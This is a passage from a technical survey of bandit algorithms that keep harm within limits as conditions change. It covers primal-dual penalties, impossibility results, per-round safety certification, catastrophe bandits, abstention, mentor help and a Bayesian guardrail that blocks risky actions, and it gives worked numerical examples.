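Guo and colleagues prevent safe rounds from lowering the price. Their rule charges an arm only for the estimated part of its harm above the limit, and the price after round t is

the larger of (old price + observed harm above the limit) and √t.

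In the example with arms A and B, this learner stops choosing A within five rounds and avoids it as long as A's harm exceeds the limit. It then earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.5375, because it cannot use B's safe rounds to offset A's harm. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses the same idea for problems with full feedback. It increases the penalty weight by the positive part of the violation and bounds the positive violation even when an adversary chooses the constraints.

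### Why no learner can guarantee both

If harm can change in any way, a learner may have to decide how much harm to accept before observing whether later rounds will offset it. Suppose a learner chooses between two arms over 10,000 rounds. Arm A always gives a reward of 1. Its harm is one unit above the limit in the first half, and in the second half it is either one unit below the limit or still one unit above it. Arm B gives no reward, and its harm is always exactly at the limit.

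If A's harm falls, playing A in every round would have met the limit on average and earned 10,000. If A's harm does not fall, only playing B in every round would have met the limit. A learner that plays A 2,500 times in the first half either misses 2,500 units of reward or has a violation of at least 2,500 that B cannot offset. Playing A more often increases the possible violation but reduces the possible regret.

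*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that the difficulty remains even if a safe arm can offset earlier harm. In the paper's game, an adversary makes each round calm or dangerous, and the learner chooses an arm at the same time.

| | Calm round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | reward 1, harm 1 below limit | reward 1, harm 1 above limit |
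| Arm B | reward 0, harm 1 below limit | reward −1, harm 1 below limit |

As long as no more than half of the rounds are dangerous, always playing A meets the limit on average and earns 1 per round. The adversary uses this as follows:

1. Make rounds dangerous until the learner has played A in at most three-quarters of all rounds so far.
2. Make the same number of rounds calm, then return to step 1.

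If the learner keeps A's share above three-quarters, step 1 never ends, and the average harm stays about half a unit or more above the limit. If the learner lets A's share fall, exactly half of all rounds have been dangerous by the end of step 2. Always playing A would then have earned 1 per round and stayed within the limit. But the learner has played A in at most seven-eighths of the rounds, so it has earned at least one-eighth of a unit less per round on average.

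The adversary can repeat this forever, so regret and violation cannot both stay sublinear. Full feedback would not help, because it would not reveal what the adversary will do next.

### Weaker benchmarks

One way around this result is to compare the learner with a lower target. Mannor and colleagues describe one that a learner can reach while meeting the limit on average. In their game, when half of the rounds are dangerous, the target is 0.5 per round instead of 1. For a single limit, they prove that no higher target is possible.

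*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) instead requires the competitor to stay within its budget over shorter stretches. In the example with 10,000 rounds, always playing A would no longer qualify, because A exceeds the limit throughout the first half.

Other algorithms guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. Suppose the harm from some mix of arms is always at least ρ below the limit. Stradi and colleagues report that the best earlier methods for adversarial constraints have sublinear regret against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward. This guarantee is of little use for rare harms. If the limit on the probability of injury is 5%, for example, ρ cannot exceed 0.05, so the fraction is below 5%.

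### Limiting how much harm changes

Stradi and colleagues keep the full benchmark, which is the best fixed mix of arms that meets the harm limit on average over the whole run, and they let rewards change in any way. Their guarantees depend on C, which measures only how much the harms change. C is the smallest possible sum, over all rounds, of the differences between the arms' mean harms and a set of fixed reference harms, one for each arm. With several harm limits, each limit has its own sum, and C is the largest.

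C depends on how long a change lasts. If one arm's harm rises from 0.02 to 0.12 for 100 of 10,000 rounds, C is 10. If it rises halfway through and stays there, C is 500. The variation budget V is instead larger for the brief change, at 0.2, than for the lasting one, at 0.1.

If the learner knows C, it can widen its confidence bounds on harm by C/n + C/T, where n is the number of observations of the arm. Regret and positive violation are then both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner needs only bandit feedback.

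If C is unknown, the algorithm ConOMD-FS achieves the same rates but has to see every arm's harm after each round. It works as follows:

1. Average each arm's harm over all rounds so far and subtract a noise allowance.
2. Keep every mix of arms whose reduced estimate is within the limit.
3. Within this set, shift probability towards the arms with better rewards, then add a small amount of uniform play.

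Because the noise allowance ignores C, step 2 may exclude the best mix. But it always allows some blend of the best mix with a safe one, and in round t the best mix can have a weight of ρ/(ρ + 2C/t) in that blend. With ρ = 0.03 and C = 10, this weight is 0.60 after 1,000 rounds and 0.94 after 10,000. A variant needs full feedback only on harm, and bandit feedback is enough for reward.

When the learner sees only the reward and harm of the arm it plays, the algorithm first plays every arm about √T times, however harmful the arm is. It also requires at least one arm whose harm is always strictly below the limit, although the learner need not know which. Positive violation is still of order √T + C, but regret rises to order √T + C√T. At T = 10,000 and C = 100, the second term is 10,000, which is as much as the learner could lose in total. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret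 is unavoidable in this case.

These bounds don't guarantee that the algorithms detect dangerous changes quickly. A learner that always plays a mix within the limit at the reference harms has a positive violation of at most C, even if it never reacts to a change. The bounds therefore show only that changes in harm don't stop the learner from finding such a mix, and finding it still takes a long time. For two arms and an error probability of 5%, the noise allowance in ConOMD-FS is still 0.14 after 10,000 rounds, so with a limit of 0.05 the algorithm accepts an arm with an observed harm of 0.19. The stated bound on positive violation is about 5,700 at that horizon even if harm never changes, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 per round until about 55 million rounds.

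### BCOMD

In *Bandits in Flux*, Si Salem (2026) combines an adjustable penalty factor for harm with a randomised learner similar to EXP3. The algorithm, bandit-feedback constrained online mirror descent (BCOMD), draws an arm and observes its loss and harm. It adds together the loss, the harm multiplied by the penalty factor, and a constant that keeps the sum from being negative. It divides this sum by the arm's probability and lowers the arm's weight according to the result. It keeps every arm's probability above a minimum of order 1/√T and then updates the penalty factor.

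The benchmark is the best mix of arms that meets the harm limit in every round, which avoids the impossibility result. BCOMD assumes that some mix stays at least ρ below the limit in every round. This assumption keeps the weight it puts on harm bounded, so the total violation over T rounds is of order √T. However, safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in that total.

The theorem's claimed bound on regret grows at the smaller of two rates, √(PT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3). P is the total distance that the best permitted mix of arms moves, and V measures changes in losses only. If the best permitted arm changes four times in T = 10,000 rounds, P is 8 and the first rate is about 283. A version of the algorithm that is not given P or V has a rate of √P × T^(2/3), or about 1,313 in the same example.

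The rate based on V cannot hold in general when harm changes. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, so V is zero. B's harm is always 0.1 below the limit. A's harm is one unit above the limit in a random three-quarters of the rounds and one unit below it in the rest. A learner that can't predict A's safe rounds can play A in only about one-sixth of all rounds without a violation proportional to T. The benchmark plays A in every safe round, a quarter of the total, so the learner's regret is at least about T/12. This example does not contradict the rate based on P, because the best permitted mix changes so often that P is proportional to T.

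The theorem's step size is also very small. For two arms, ρ = 0.03 and T = 10,000, μ is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, so even if every play caused an injury, the price would rise to only about 0.0003. Si Salem's experiment used step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.02 and set the added constant to zero, so the theorem does not cover the version he tested.

The experiment had 25 simulated arms, about two-thirds of them 0.25 above the harm limit and the rest 0.25 below it. Si Salem shifted the losses and harms along by five arms six times, at regular intervals, and added noise. After he tuned both methods by grid search, BCOMD had lower total loss and lower violation than R-GP-UCB, which restarts at intervals. The interval between shifts is 200 rounds in the paper's text but 2,000 in a figure caption. He tried restart intervals of 2,000 to 8,000 rounds for R-GP-UCB, so with shifts every 200 rounds the run would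 have ended before the first restart. With either shift interval, the evidence is weak because the experiment compared BCOMD with only one other method on one simulated problem.

### Sliding windows and restarts

Guo and colleagues also combine their one-way penalty with a sliding window. Their options form a continuous range, and they estimate reward and harm with a Gaussian process. Regret and positive violation are both of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4), ignoring factors that depend on the statistical model, where V includes changes in both reward and harm. With V = 1 and T = 10,000, V^(1/4) T^(3/4) is 1,000 and the window is about 100 rounds.

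The user has to know V, and the confidence bounds also include the amount of change within the current window. Guo and colleagues suggest removing the need to know V by using the method behind MASTER, but its alarms cannot be triggered at ordinary horizons, as described earlier. Their estimate of harm is a lower confidence bound, so the learner tries options that might be safe, although they call the estimate "pessimistic". In a simulation of 500 rounds with two changes, their method had the lowest regret and the lowest positive violation of the methods they compared.

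Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, restart a primal-dual learner at intervals. They study problems divided into episodes, where each action also affects the next state. The user must know variation budgets for the whole run, and either how much the constraints change between restarts or a margin by which some policy always meets them. With a known margin and a small set of states, the bounds on regret and violation both grow like the 2/3 power of the number of episodes. Both bounds are divided by the margin, so they are about 33 times larger with a margin of 0.03 than with a margin of 1.

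### Fixed budgets for harm

A budget is a total that the learner must never exceed. In a bandit with knapsacks, each play draws on one or more budgets, and the run ends when any of them runs out. The learner can also choose a null arm, which gives no reward and uses no budget. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) treats budgets and ordinary limits together. Its algorithm switches to the null arm just before a budget runs out, but it may violate the other limits by order √T.

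A budget makes change harder to handle, because harm in one round leaves less room for harm later. Liu, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, show this with a budget of 5,000 units for 10,000 rounds. Apart from the null arm, there is one arm, which uses one unit per play and gives a reward of 1 in the first half and either 1.2 or 0.8 in the second. A learner that has used at least half of its budget by the halfway point loses at least 500 in reward if the arm's reward rises. A learner that has used less loses at least 500 if the arm's reward falls. The variation budget is only 0.2, but in general the regret from one such change is proportional to the number of rounds, T.

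Liu and colleagues therefore add a measure W, which sums how far each round's rewards and costs are from their averages over the run. Like C, W grows with the length of a change, and it is 1,000 in this example. Their algorithm estimates rewards and costs over a sliding window. In each round, it picks a mix of arms that would use up the budget evenly over the run. For rewards alone, spending the budget evenly loses at most 2W compared with the best plan.

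If rewards and harms can change without restriction, a learner can guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks*, note that this fraction shrinks as the budget gets tighter. They prove better guarantees for problems that stay close to stationary, with the largest improvement for small budgets.

### Comparing the guarantees

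The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The regret rates are not directly comparable because Stradi and colleagues measure regret against a fixed mix, while the others use one that can change over time.

| Method | Feedback on harm | Prior knowledge | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues, C known | chosen arm | T, C | √T + C | positive, √T + C |
| Stradi and colleagues, ConOMD-FS | every arm | T | √T + C | positive, √T + C |
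| Stradi and colleagues, bandit version | chosen arm | T | √T + C√T | positive, √T + C |
| Si Salem, BCOMD | chosen arm | T, P, V, ρ | √(PT) | with offsetting, √T |
| Si Salem, adaptive version | chosen arm | ρ | √P × T^(2/3) | with offsetting, √T |
| Guo and colleagues, sliding window | chosen option | T, V, change within window | V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | positive, V^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Liu and colleagues, sliding window | chosen arm | T, V, budget | depends on V and W | none, play stops |

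The methods by Stradi and colleagues and by Si Salem also all assume that some arm or mix of arms always has harm strictly below the limit. When harm can change freely, no method in the table achieves a positive violation of order √T with bandit feedback and an unknown amount of change.

### When a limit on the total is suitable

A limit on violation suits harms that offset each other. A factory that uses too much electricity in one hour and less in the next may still use the planned amount over the month. Ding and Lavaei's examples are supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run. For such problems, the best mix in the primal-dual example is a sensible choice, even though it uses arm A at twice the limit.

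Injuries to different people do not offset each other, and neither do harms with a threshold, such as a toxic dose or a flood. For these, positive violation is a better measure, but bounding it still does not restrict when the harm occurs. With 10,000 patients and a limit of 5%, a positive violation of 100 could mean a risk one percentage point above the limit for every patient, or 50 points above it for 200 patients in a row.

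A fixed budget caps total harm but has the same problem with timing. A clinic with 10,000 patients and a budget of 500 injuries could use up the budget by giving a drug with a 10% injury risk to the first 5,000. It would then have to play the null arm, leaving the other 5,000 untreated.

Shorter accounting periods make such clusters less likely, but chance then has a larger effect on the injury rate in each period. If a drug's true risk is 5%, a group of 100 patients has more than five injuries about 38% of the time. A user who wants to protect each small group therefore has to limit the estimated risk before each treatment instead of counting injuries afterwards.

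## Keeping every round within a harm limit

If a learner has to stay within the harm limit in every round, it cannot make up for a harmful round later, so an arm must be known to be safe before the learner plays it. The learner has no data in the first round, so the user has to supply a baseline action that they already know satisfies the limit. The learner can play any other arm only if it has an upper bound on that arm's harm that is within the limit. If harm can change, this bound has to hold for the coming round, so the user also has to know how fast harm can rise.

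### What slack allows

The slack of a baseline action is the harm limit minus the action's harm. With a limit of 0.05 and a baseline harm of 0.02, the slack is 0.03.

Slack between the baseline's harm and the limit lets the learner try an arm it knows nothing about. Suppose it plays the untested arm with probability p and the baseline otherwise. Harm cannot exceed 1, so the average harm is at most 0.02(1 − p) + p, which stays within 0.05 if p is at most about 3.1%. If the slack were 0.003 instead of 0.03, the learner could try the new arm in only about 0.3% of rounds. Liaw and Plaut (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that earlier work with a safe fallback action generally relies on both bounded harm and known slack, and that its guarantees typically get worse in inverse proportion to the slack.

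However, only the average harm is within the limit, as with any random mix of arms, and a patient who gets the untested drug faces its full risk. The learner can keep each arm it plays within the limit only if there is some reason to believe that an untested arm resembles a tested one.

### Enlarging the set of certified actions

Measuring the harm of one dose of a drug can show whether a higher dose is safe. Suppose harm is a measured quantity, such as a rise in a blood marker, and is proportional to the dose. The limit is 0.05, and the user knows only that a full dose has a harm of at most 0.5. A tenth of a dose is then safe, because its harm is at most 0.05. Measurements at that dose lower the upper bound on the harm of a full dose, which shows that a higher dose is also safe. The user can then measure at the higher dose and repeat the process.

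If the true harm of a full dose is 0.08 and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the certified dose grows as follows. The table uses 95% bounds and assumes that the estimates are exactly right.

| Plays so far | Upper bound on harm of a full dose | Certified dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.162 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.094 | 0.53 |

The highest dose that is actually safe is 0.625. The learner approaches it from below, and higher doses also make its measurements more informative.

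*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) extends this to actions with several components, such as a combination of drugs. In each round, the algorithm chooses an action that would be permitted if harm were as low as the data allow. It then scales the whole action down towards zero, the baseline, until even the highest plausible harm is within the limit. This keeps the proportions of the combination the same, so the algorithm collects data on the combination it chose.

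For a fixed harm function, Hutchinson and colleagues prove regret of order √T over T rounds and, with high probability, no violation in any round. Earlier methods began with about T^(2/3) rounds of exploration and had regret of that order. At T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464. After each round, the learner sees the entire reward function but only a noisy measurement of the harm of its own action. If the harm function is instead redrawn each round from a fixed distribution, the guarantee covers only expected harm.

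Even when expected harm is within the limit, the harm that occurs may not be. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised harm instead. They study doses whose harm has a mean and a spread that both grow with the dose, and require the harm to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ in each round. It is enough that

g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit,

where g is the strength of the dose between 0 and 1, m is the mean harm at full strength and κ measures the noise. Suppose m = 0.5, κ = 0.2, the limit is 0.6 and δ = 0.05. A rule for expected harm permits the full dose, although with normally distributed noise the harm would exceed 0.6 about 31% of the time. The rule for realised harm permits a strength of at most 0.61.

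The baseline is a dose of zero. The learner replaces the unknown m with an upper bound estimated from patient characteristics. Those characteristics can change in any way from round to round, but their relation to harm must stay fixed. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.05 it allows harm to exceed the limit in an average of 500 out of 10,000 rounds.

### When the certified set shrinks

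As long as harm is fixed, a certified action stays certified, and at worst the learner makes no further progress. Suppose instead that after the 300 plays in the table, the harm of a full dose may rise by up to 0.0001 per round. Over 200 rounds without new measurements, the upper bound on that harm rises from 0.094 to 0.114, and the certified dose falls from 0.53 to 0.44. A learner that still treated 0.53 as safe could cause a harm of 0.06.

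The baseline can become unsafe too. A tenth of a dose is safe only while a full dose has a harm of at most 0.5. A dose of zero never causes harm from the drug, but leaving a patient untreated may cause harm that this model doesn't include.

Li and colleagues' TVSafeOpt algorithm certifies an option only if it is close to one certified in the previous round, and that earlier option's safety margin is large enough to cover the distance between the two plus one more round of change. The theorem covers the safety of certified options but does not guarantee that any will remain. If none do, the algorithm stops, so the user needs a plan for that case. The guarantee of near-optimal reward applies only when rewards and safety have stopped changing.

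### Slowly changing constraints

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* proves that a learner can satisfy a changing constraint in every round and still have sublinear dynamic regret. Let gₜ(x) be the harm of action x in round t minus the limit, so that x is safe if gₜ(x) ≤ 0. The learner picks an action from a continuous range and then sees the whole loss function fₜ and the whole constraint function gₜ. The main assumptions are as follows:

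- For every action, g changes by at most δ from one round to the next.
- The learner knows one action that is safe in round 1.
- In every round, some action is below the limit by at least G.
- Both functions are smooth and convex, and the loss curves upwards at a minimum rate μ.

The simplest algorithm solves the previous round's problem with a tighter limit. It plays the action with the lowest fₜ₋₁ among those that satisfy

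gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0.

Since g can rise by at most δ, gₜ(x) ≤ gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0, so the action is still safe in round t.

The regret is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f and V_g = δT are the variation budgets for the losses and constraints. If the losses stay fixed and δ = 0.0001, this expression equals 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, or 0.01 per round in both cases. For regret to be sublinear, δ must shrink as the horizon grows. If the losses do not have a minimum curvature, the rate rises to (V_f + V_g)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which is about 464 in the 10,000-round example.

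Solving the constrained problem exactly in every round can be slow. A faster algorithm uses a price λ on harm and prepares for round t like this:

1. Find the action that minimises fₜ₋₁ + λgₜ₋₁ at the current price.
2. Calculate that action's excess over the tighter limit, e = gₜ₋₁(x) + δ.
3. Add γe to the price, but never let it fall below zero.
4. Play the action that minimises fₜ₋₁ + λgₜ₋₁ at the new price.

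The action in step 4 is safe if its own excess is at most zero, so it is enough to prove that step 3 always moves the price far enough and never lowers it too far. This requires different step sizes γ for raising and lowering the price.

If the excess e is negative or zero, the Lagrange multiplier can fall. The excess changes by at most L²/μ per unit change in the multiplier, where L is the steepest slope of g. If γ is at most μ/L², lowering the multiplier therefore raises the excess by at most |e|, so the excess stays at or below zero.

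If e is positive, the price must rise enough to remove the whole excess at once. The paper uses the slack G to show that the required increase is at most 2e/m, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the problem as a function of the price, so any γ of at least 2/m is enough. Since m shrinks at least as fast as G², halving the slack requires a step at least four times as large.

The primal-dual methods for total harm raise and lower the penalty on harm by the same small step, and they raise it only after harm has occurred. Here the learner tests each penalty on the previous round's functions before acting. To do so, it has to know how harmful the actions it did not take would have been, which bandit feedback does not reveal. A hospital, for example, would have to learn after each round what every possible dose would have done. The theorem therefore does not cover a learner that sees only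 the outcome of the dose it gave.

### Calculating the margin

Suppose harm is again proportional to the dose. The limit is 0.05, a full dose had a harm of 0.10 in the last round, and δ is 0.002. Without a margin, the learner would give half a dose. If the harm of a full dose then rose to 0.102, half a dose would have a harm of 0.051, which is over the limit. Under the tighter limit, the dose x must satisfy 0.10x + 0.002 ≤ 0.05, so the learner can give at most 0.48 of a full dose. After the same rise, that dose would have a harm of about 0.049.

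If results arrive late, the margin has to cover every round since the last known one.

| Age of the latest result, in rounds | Margin | Largest certified dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.050 | 0 |

With bandit feedback, the margin also has to cover noise. Suppose the learner gives about the same dose in every round and each measurement of harm has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. It averages the last w measurements, which by the earlier formula may understate the next harm by up to δ(w + 1)/2. For a 95% bound, the whole margin is

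0.002(w + 1)/2 + 1.645 × 0.01/√w.

This is smallest at w = 4, where it is 0.013 and the certified dose is 0.37. But a 95% bound may fail in 5% of rounds. To have a 95% chance that the bound holds in all 10,000 rounds, the user can allow an error probability of 0.000005 per round. The multiplier then rises from 1.645 to 4.42, the best window grows from 4 to 8, and the certified dose falls to 0.25, about half the dose possible with full feedback.

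This works because the measurements are precise. Suppose harm were instead a yes-or-no event whose probability could rise by 0.002 per round. By the earlier formula √(6d), even a record with no harmful events could not establish that this probability is below 0.11, so the learner could not certify from its own data that any dose meets a limit of 0.05.

### Doing no worse than a baseline policy

Users sometimes want every choice to do nearly as well as current practice. In *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, Das, Radji and colleagues (2026) study a learner that recommends one of several arms to each user in a group, such as farmers who test fertilisers over many seasons. The baseline policy is a fixed mix of arms, and each recommended arm must have a mean reward of at least (1 − ε) times the baseline's. If the baseline's mean reward is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 0.45.

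The learner does not know the baseline's mean, so the Dri-MED algorithm uses an upper bound on it. If the estimate is 0.50 with an allowance of 0.04, the upper bound is 0.54 and the required reward is 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.486. An arm whose lower bound is 0.40 falls short by 0.086. Dri-MED multiplies that arm's weight by exp(−ν × 0.086), where ν is a penalty that rises after apparent violations. With ν = 20, the arm keeps 18% of its weight, so the learner can still choose it. Dri-MED also deliberately plays arms on which it has too little data.

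The guarantee therefore allows some violations. Their expected number is of order d, the number of features that describe the arms, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the fact that an arm worse than the baseline must earn much less than the best arm. If the best arm earns 0.6, each play of an arm below 0.45 adds more than 0.15 to the total regret, so the number of violations is less than the total regret divided by 0.15.

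The arms' mean rewards stay fixed, although the title mentions "context drifts". Only the noise level changes, and the learner knows it for each choice. An arm that meets the requirement once therefore always meets it. Das and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If means could drift, the same argument would give a much weaker result. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and a variation budget of 1, the regret rate is 585, which would allow about 3,900 violations.

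In simulations with ten users, five arms and 1,000 episodes, Dri-MED's violation rate fell quickly to zero after some initial exploration, while four other methods kept violating the requirement. Those four ignore the requirement, so the comparison does not show whether Dri-MED is safer than other methods designed to meet such a requirement.

### Harms too large to average out

Some harms are so large that no later reward can make up for them. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of one million. EXP3's regret bound is proportional to the range of possible payoffs, so it becomes about a million times larger, which is too large to be useful.

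A catastrophe bandit avoids this by letting the learner examine an arm without suffering the consequences, for example in a simulation or by asking people to judge a proposed action. In the simplest version, the learner explores this way first and then commits to one arm. Ordinary sampling would take far too long because dangerous situations are very rare. The learner therefore samples situations from a guess about where catastrophes happen and corrects for the difference between the sampled and actual frequencies. It also caps the penalty for a catastrophe, since a large enough penalty already rules out an arm.

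The guess can be wrong, as long as it gives every dangerous situation at least 1/a of its true share of the risk. With a = 10, two arms, an error probability of 5% and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the learner needs about 86,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with 6 × 10¹⁴ without the guess. The method also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in real use, and at least one arm must carry no risk of catastrophe.

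A second version allows rewards and risks to change in any way. In each round, the learner picks an arm and then decides at random whether to examine it or use it. Examining the arm shows the learner its reward and risk but earns nothing, while using it earns the payoff but shows nothing. The ideal probability of examining an arm with risk C is C/(zτ), up to a maximum of 1, where z is the largest expected loss from catastrophe that the learner accepts in one round. With z = 10, the learner examines an arm 1% of the time if its risk is one in ten million. If the risk is one in 100,000 or more, the learner always examines the arm and so never uses it.

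Both the regret and the number of examinations are then of order T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. For a million rounds, that is about 100,000 examinations. But the learner needs an overestimate of each arm's ideal probability in every round, and these overestimates must not be too high in total. The method can cope with changing risks only because someone else supplies up-to-date estimates before each choice. If an estimate is too low, the learner may use a catastrophic arm.

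### Abstaining from unfamiliar cases

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner with no simulator and no warnings. In each round it sees an input, such as a patient's record, and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have done. Following the policy gives an expected reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The policy works well on a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

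If every input is far from the typical one, caution cannot prevent regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose L = 1 and all 1,000 inputs are at a distance of 1,000. The policy may earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. A single wrong attempt loses 999, and never trying may forgo 1,000 in total.

The algorithm therefore abstains on inputs further than ln T from the typical one. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the data show that the policy does harm there, after which it always abstains in that cell. For T = 10,000 and L = 1, the boundary is about 9.2 from the typical input, so one attempt can lose up to about 9 units on average. This caps each expected loss, but it does not keep every round within a fixed harm limit.

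With one-dimensional inputs, the regret bound is of order T^(2/3)(ln T)², plus the expected number of inputs beyond the boundary. Ignoring constants, the first part alone is about 39,000 at T = 10,000, while a learner that always abstains loses at most 10,000. The bound does not fall below the maximum loss from always abstaining until about 24 million rounds.

The regret guarantee assumes that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution and that the policy's reward for each input never changes. If the inputs drift away from the typical input, the learner abstains more and more often. It avoids large losses, but its regret can grow in proportion to T.

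A change in the policy's rewards is more dangerous. Like the elimination rule described earlier, the algorithm reacts slowly when a cell gets worse and cannot detect when an abandoned cell improves. If the policy earns 0.5 per attempt in a cell for 1,000 attempts and then loses 5 per attempt, the cell's average takes another 100 attempts to fall to zero. Even the cap on a single loss can fail, because the policy may stop working on typical inputs. Liaw and Plaut leave drifting inputs and less regular rewards to future work.

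### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and recommends giving high-stakes systems a designated supervisor they can ask for help. Liaw and Plaut illustrate why outside information can be necessary with a choice between two actions, one with unlimited reward and the other with unlimited loss. A learner on its own can only guess which is which, but one correct answer from a mentor is enough to identify the right action. Liaw and Plaut object that a supervisor for every system may be impractical, and that help may come too late.

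When harm drifts, a mentor's answers also go out of date. Suppose the mentor correctly reports that an arm's harm is 0.02, the limit is 0.05 and harm can rise by 0.0005 per round. The arm will stay within the limit for 60 rounds, so the learner needs about 167 such answers per arm over 10,000 rounds. If the mentor takes 20 rounds to reply and reports the harm at the time of the question, the learner has to ask again every 40 rounds or abstain while it waits. If harm can jump, the learner has to ask before every play.

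## Blocking actions with a Bayesian bound on harm

A learner without a mentor can still be cautious by considering every explanation of its data that remains plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a guardrail, a rule that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. They intend it for AI systems but tested it on a bandit.

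The user lists a set of theories and assigns each a prior probability. Each theory gives a probability for everything the learner might observe, and a probability that each action causes harm. As data arrive, the learner calculates each theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior times the probability it gave to the data. The guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold C.

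Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's.

Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the check takes place before each action because tests before deployment cover only selected cases, and a system that passes them may still be dangerous in other conditions.

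### An example with three theories

Suppose a new drug injures 1%, 4% or 20% of patients, and each rate has a prior probability of 1/3. Ten patients in a trial elsewhere have taken it without injury.

| Injury rate | Posterior | Posterior × injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.013 |

The last column sums to an average injury rate of 3.4%, which is within a 5% limit. But the 20% theory still has a posterior probability of 0.06, and a guardrail will block the drug if it treats that theory as plausible.

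### The bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 applies when all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm, which is the 4% theory in the example. The proposition assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that they all differ, and that the true one has a positive prior. Then, from some number N of observations onwards,

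harm under the true theory ≤ harm under the theory with the highest (posterior × harm).

With enough independent data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other theory. If another theory still has the highest product of posterior and harm probability, its harm probability must be higher than the true theory's, because its posterior is lower. Its harm probability is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

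However, the proposition does not give the value of N. If the drug's true injury rate is 20%, the estimate of 4% after ten patients is far too low, and the user cannot tell that N has not yet been reached. The proposition also assumes a fixed distribution, so it does not cover harm that changes over time.

### The bound for dependent data

Proposition 4.5 doesn't require independence, so a theory can describe a whole sequence of observations, including changes over time. For example, "the injury rate is 2% for 1,000 rounds and 12% afterwards" is a single theory.

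To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. The theory in position n belongs to the plausible set if

pₙ ≥ α (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. With α = 1, the set contains only the most likely theory, and a smaller α admits more. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every action,

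harm under the true theory ≤ the highest harm under any theory in the plausible set.

In the drug example with δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.033. With α = 0.03, the 20% theory is in the set after ten patients, so the guardrail blocks the drug. After 14 patients without an injury, the theory's posterior falls just below 0.03, so the theory leaves the set and the drug passes with an upper bound of 4%. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of 14 patients in a row without an injury is 4.4%.

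The proof that the true theory stays in the set uses 1/p, where p is the true theory's posterior. In the example, 1/p starts at 3. If the true rate is 20%, 1/p becomes 1.25 if the first patient is injured (probability 0.2) and 3.44 if not (probability 0.8), so its expected value is still 3.

Bengio and colleagues show that the average of 1/p never rises, whatever the list of theories. A positive number whose average never rises has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, since a higher chance would raise the average. So there is at least a 90% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below a tenth of its prior. If α is less than a tenth of that prior, there is at least a 90% chance that the posterior always stays above α. The posteriors in the formula add up to at most 1, so a posterior above α is enough to keep the true theory in the set.

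The guarantee covers only the estimate of harm, so an action that the guardrail permits can still cause harm with a probability of up to C.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit with 10 arms and episodes of up to 25 rounds. At the start of each episode, the simulation gives every arm ten random features, each 0 or 1, which the learner can see. It also draws a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions in which both the arm and the hidden vector have a 1, and each reward has normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible vectors is a theory, and all are equally likely at first. The learner picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward.

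If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards therefore cause the harm, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The researchers set E to the expected highest mean reward of any arm, which is about 4.1 when averaged over random features and vectors. With this threshold, the bandit explodes on 1.7% of plays of an arm with a mean reward of 2, 13% for a mean of 3, and 45% for a mean of 4.

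The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C. One "cheats" by using the true theory. An episode also ends, without an explosion, if the guardrail rejects every arm.

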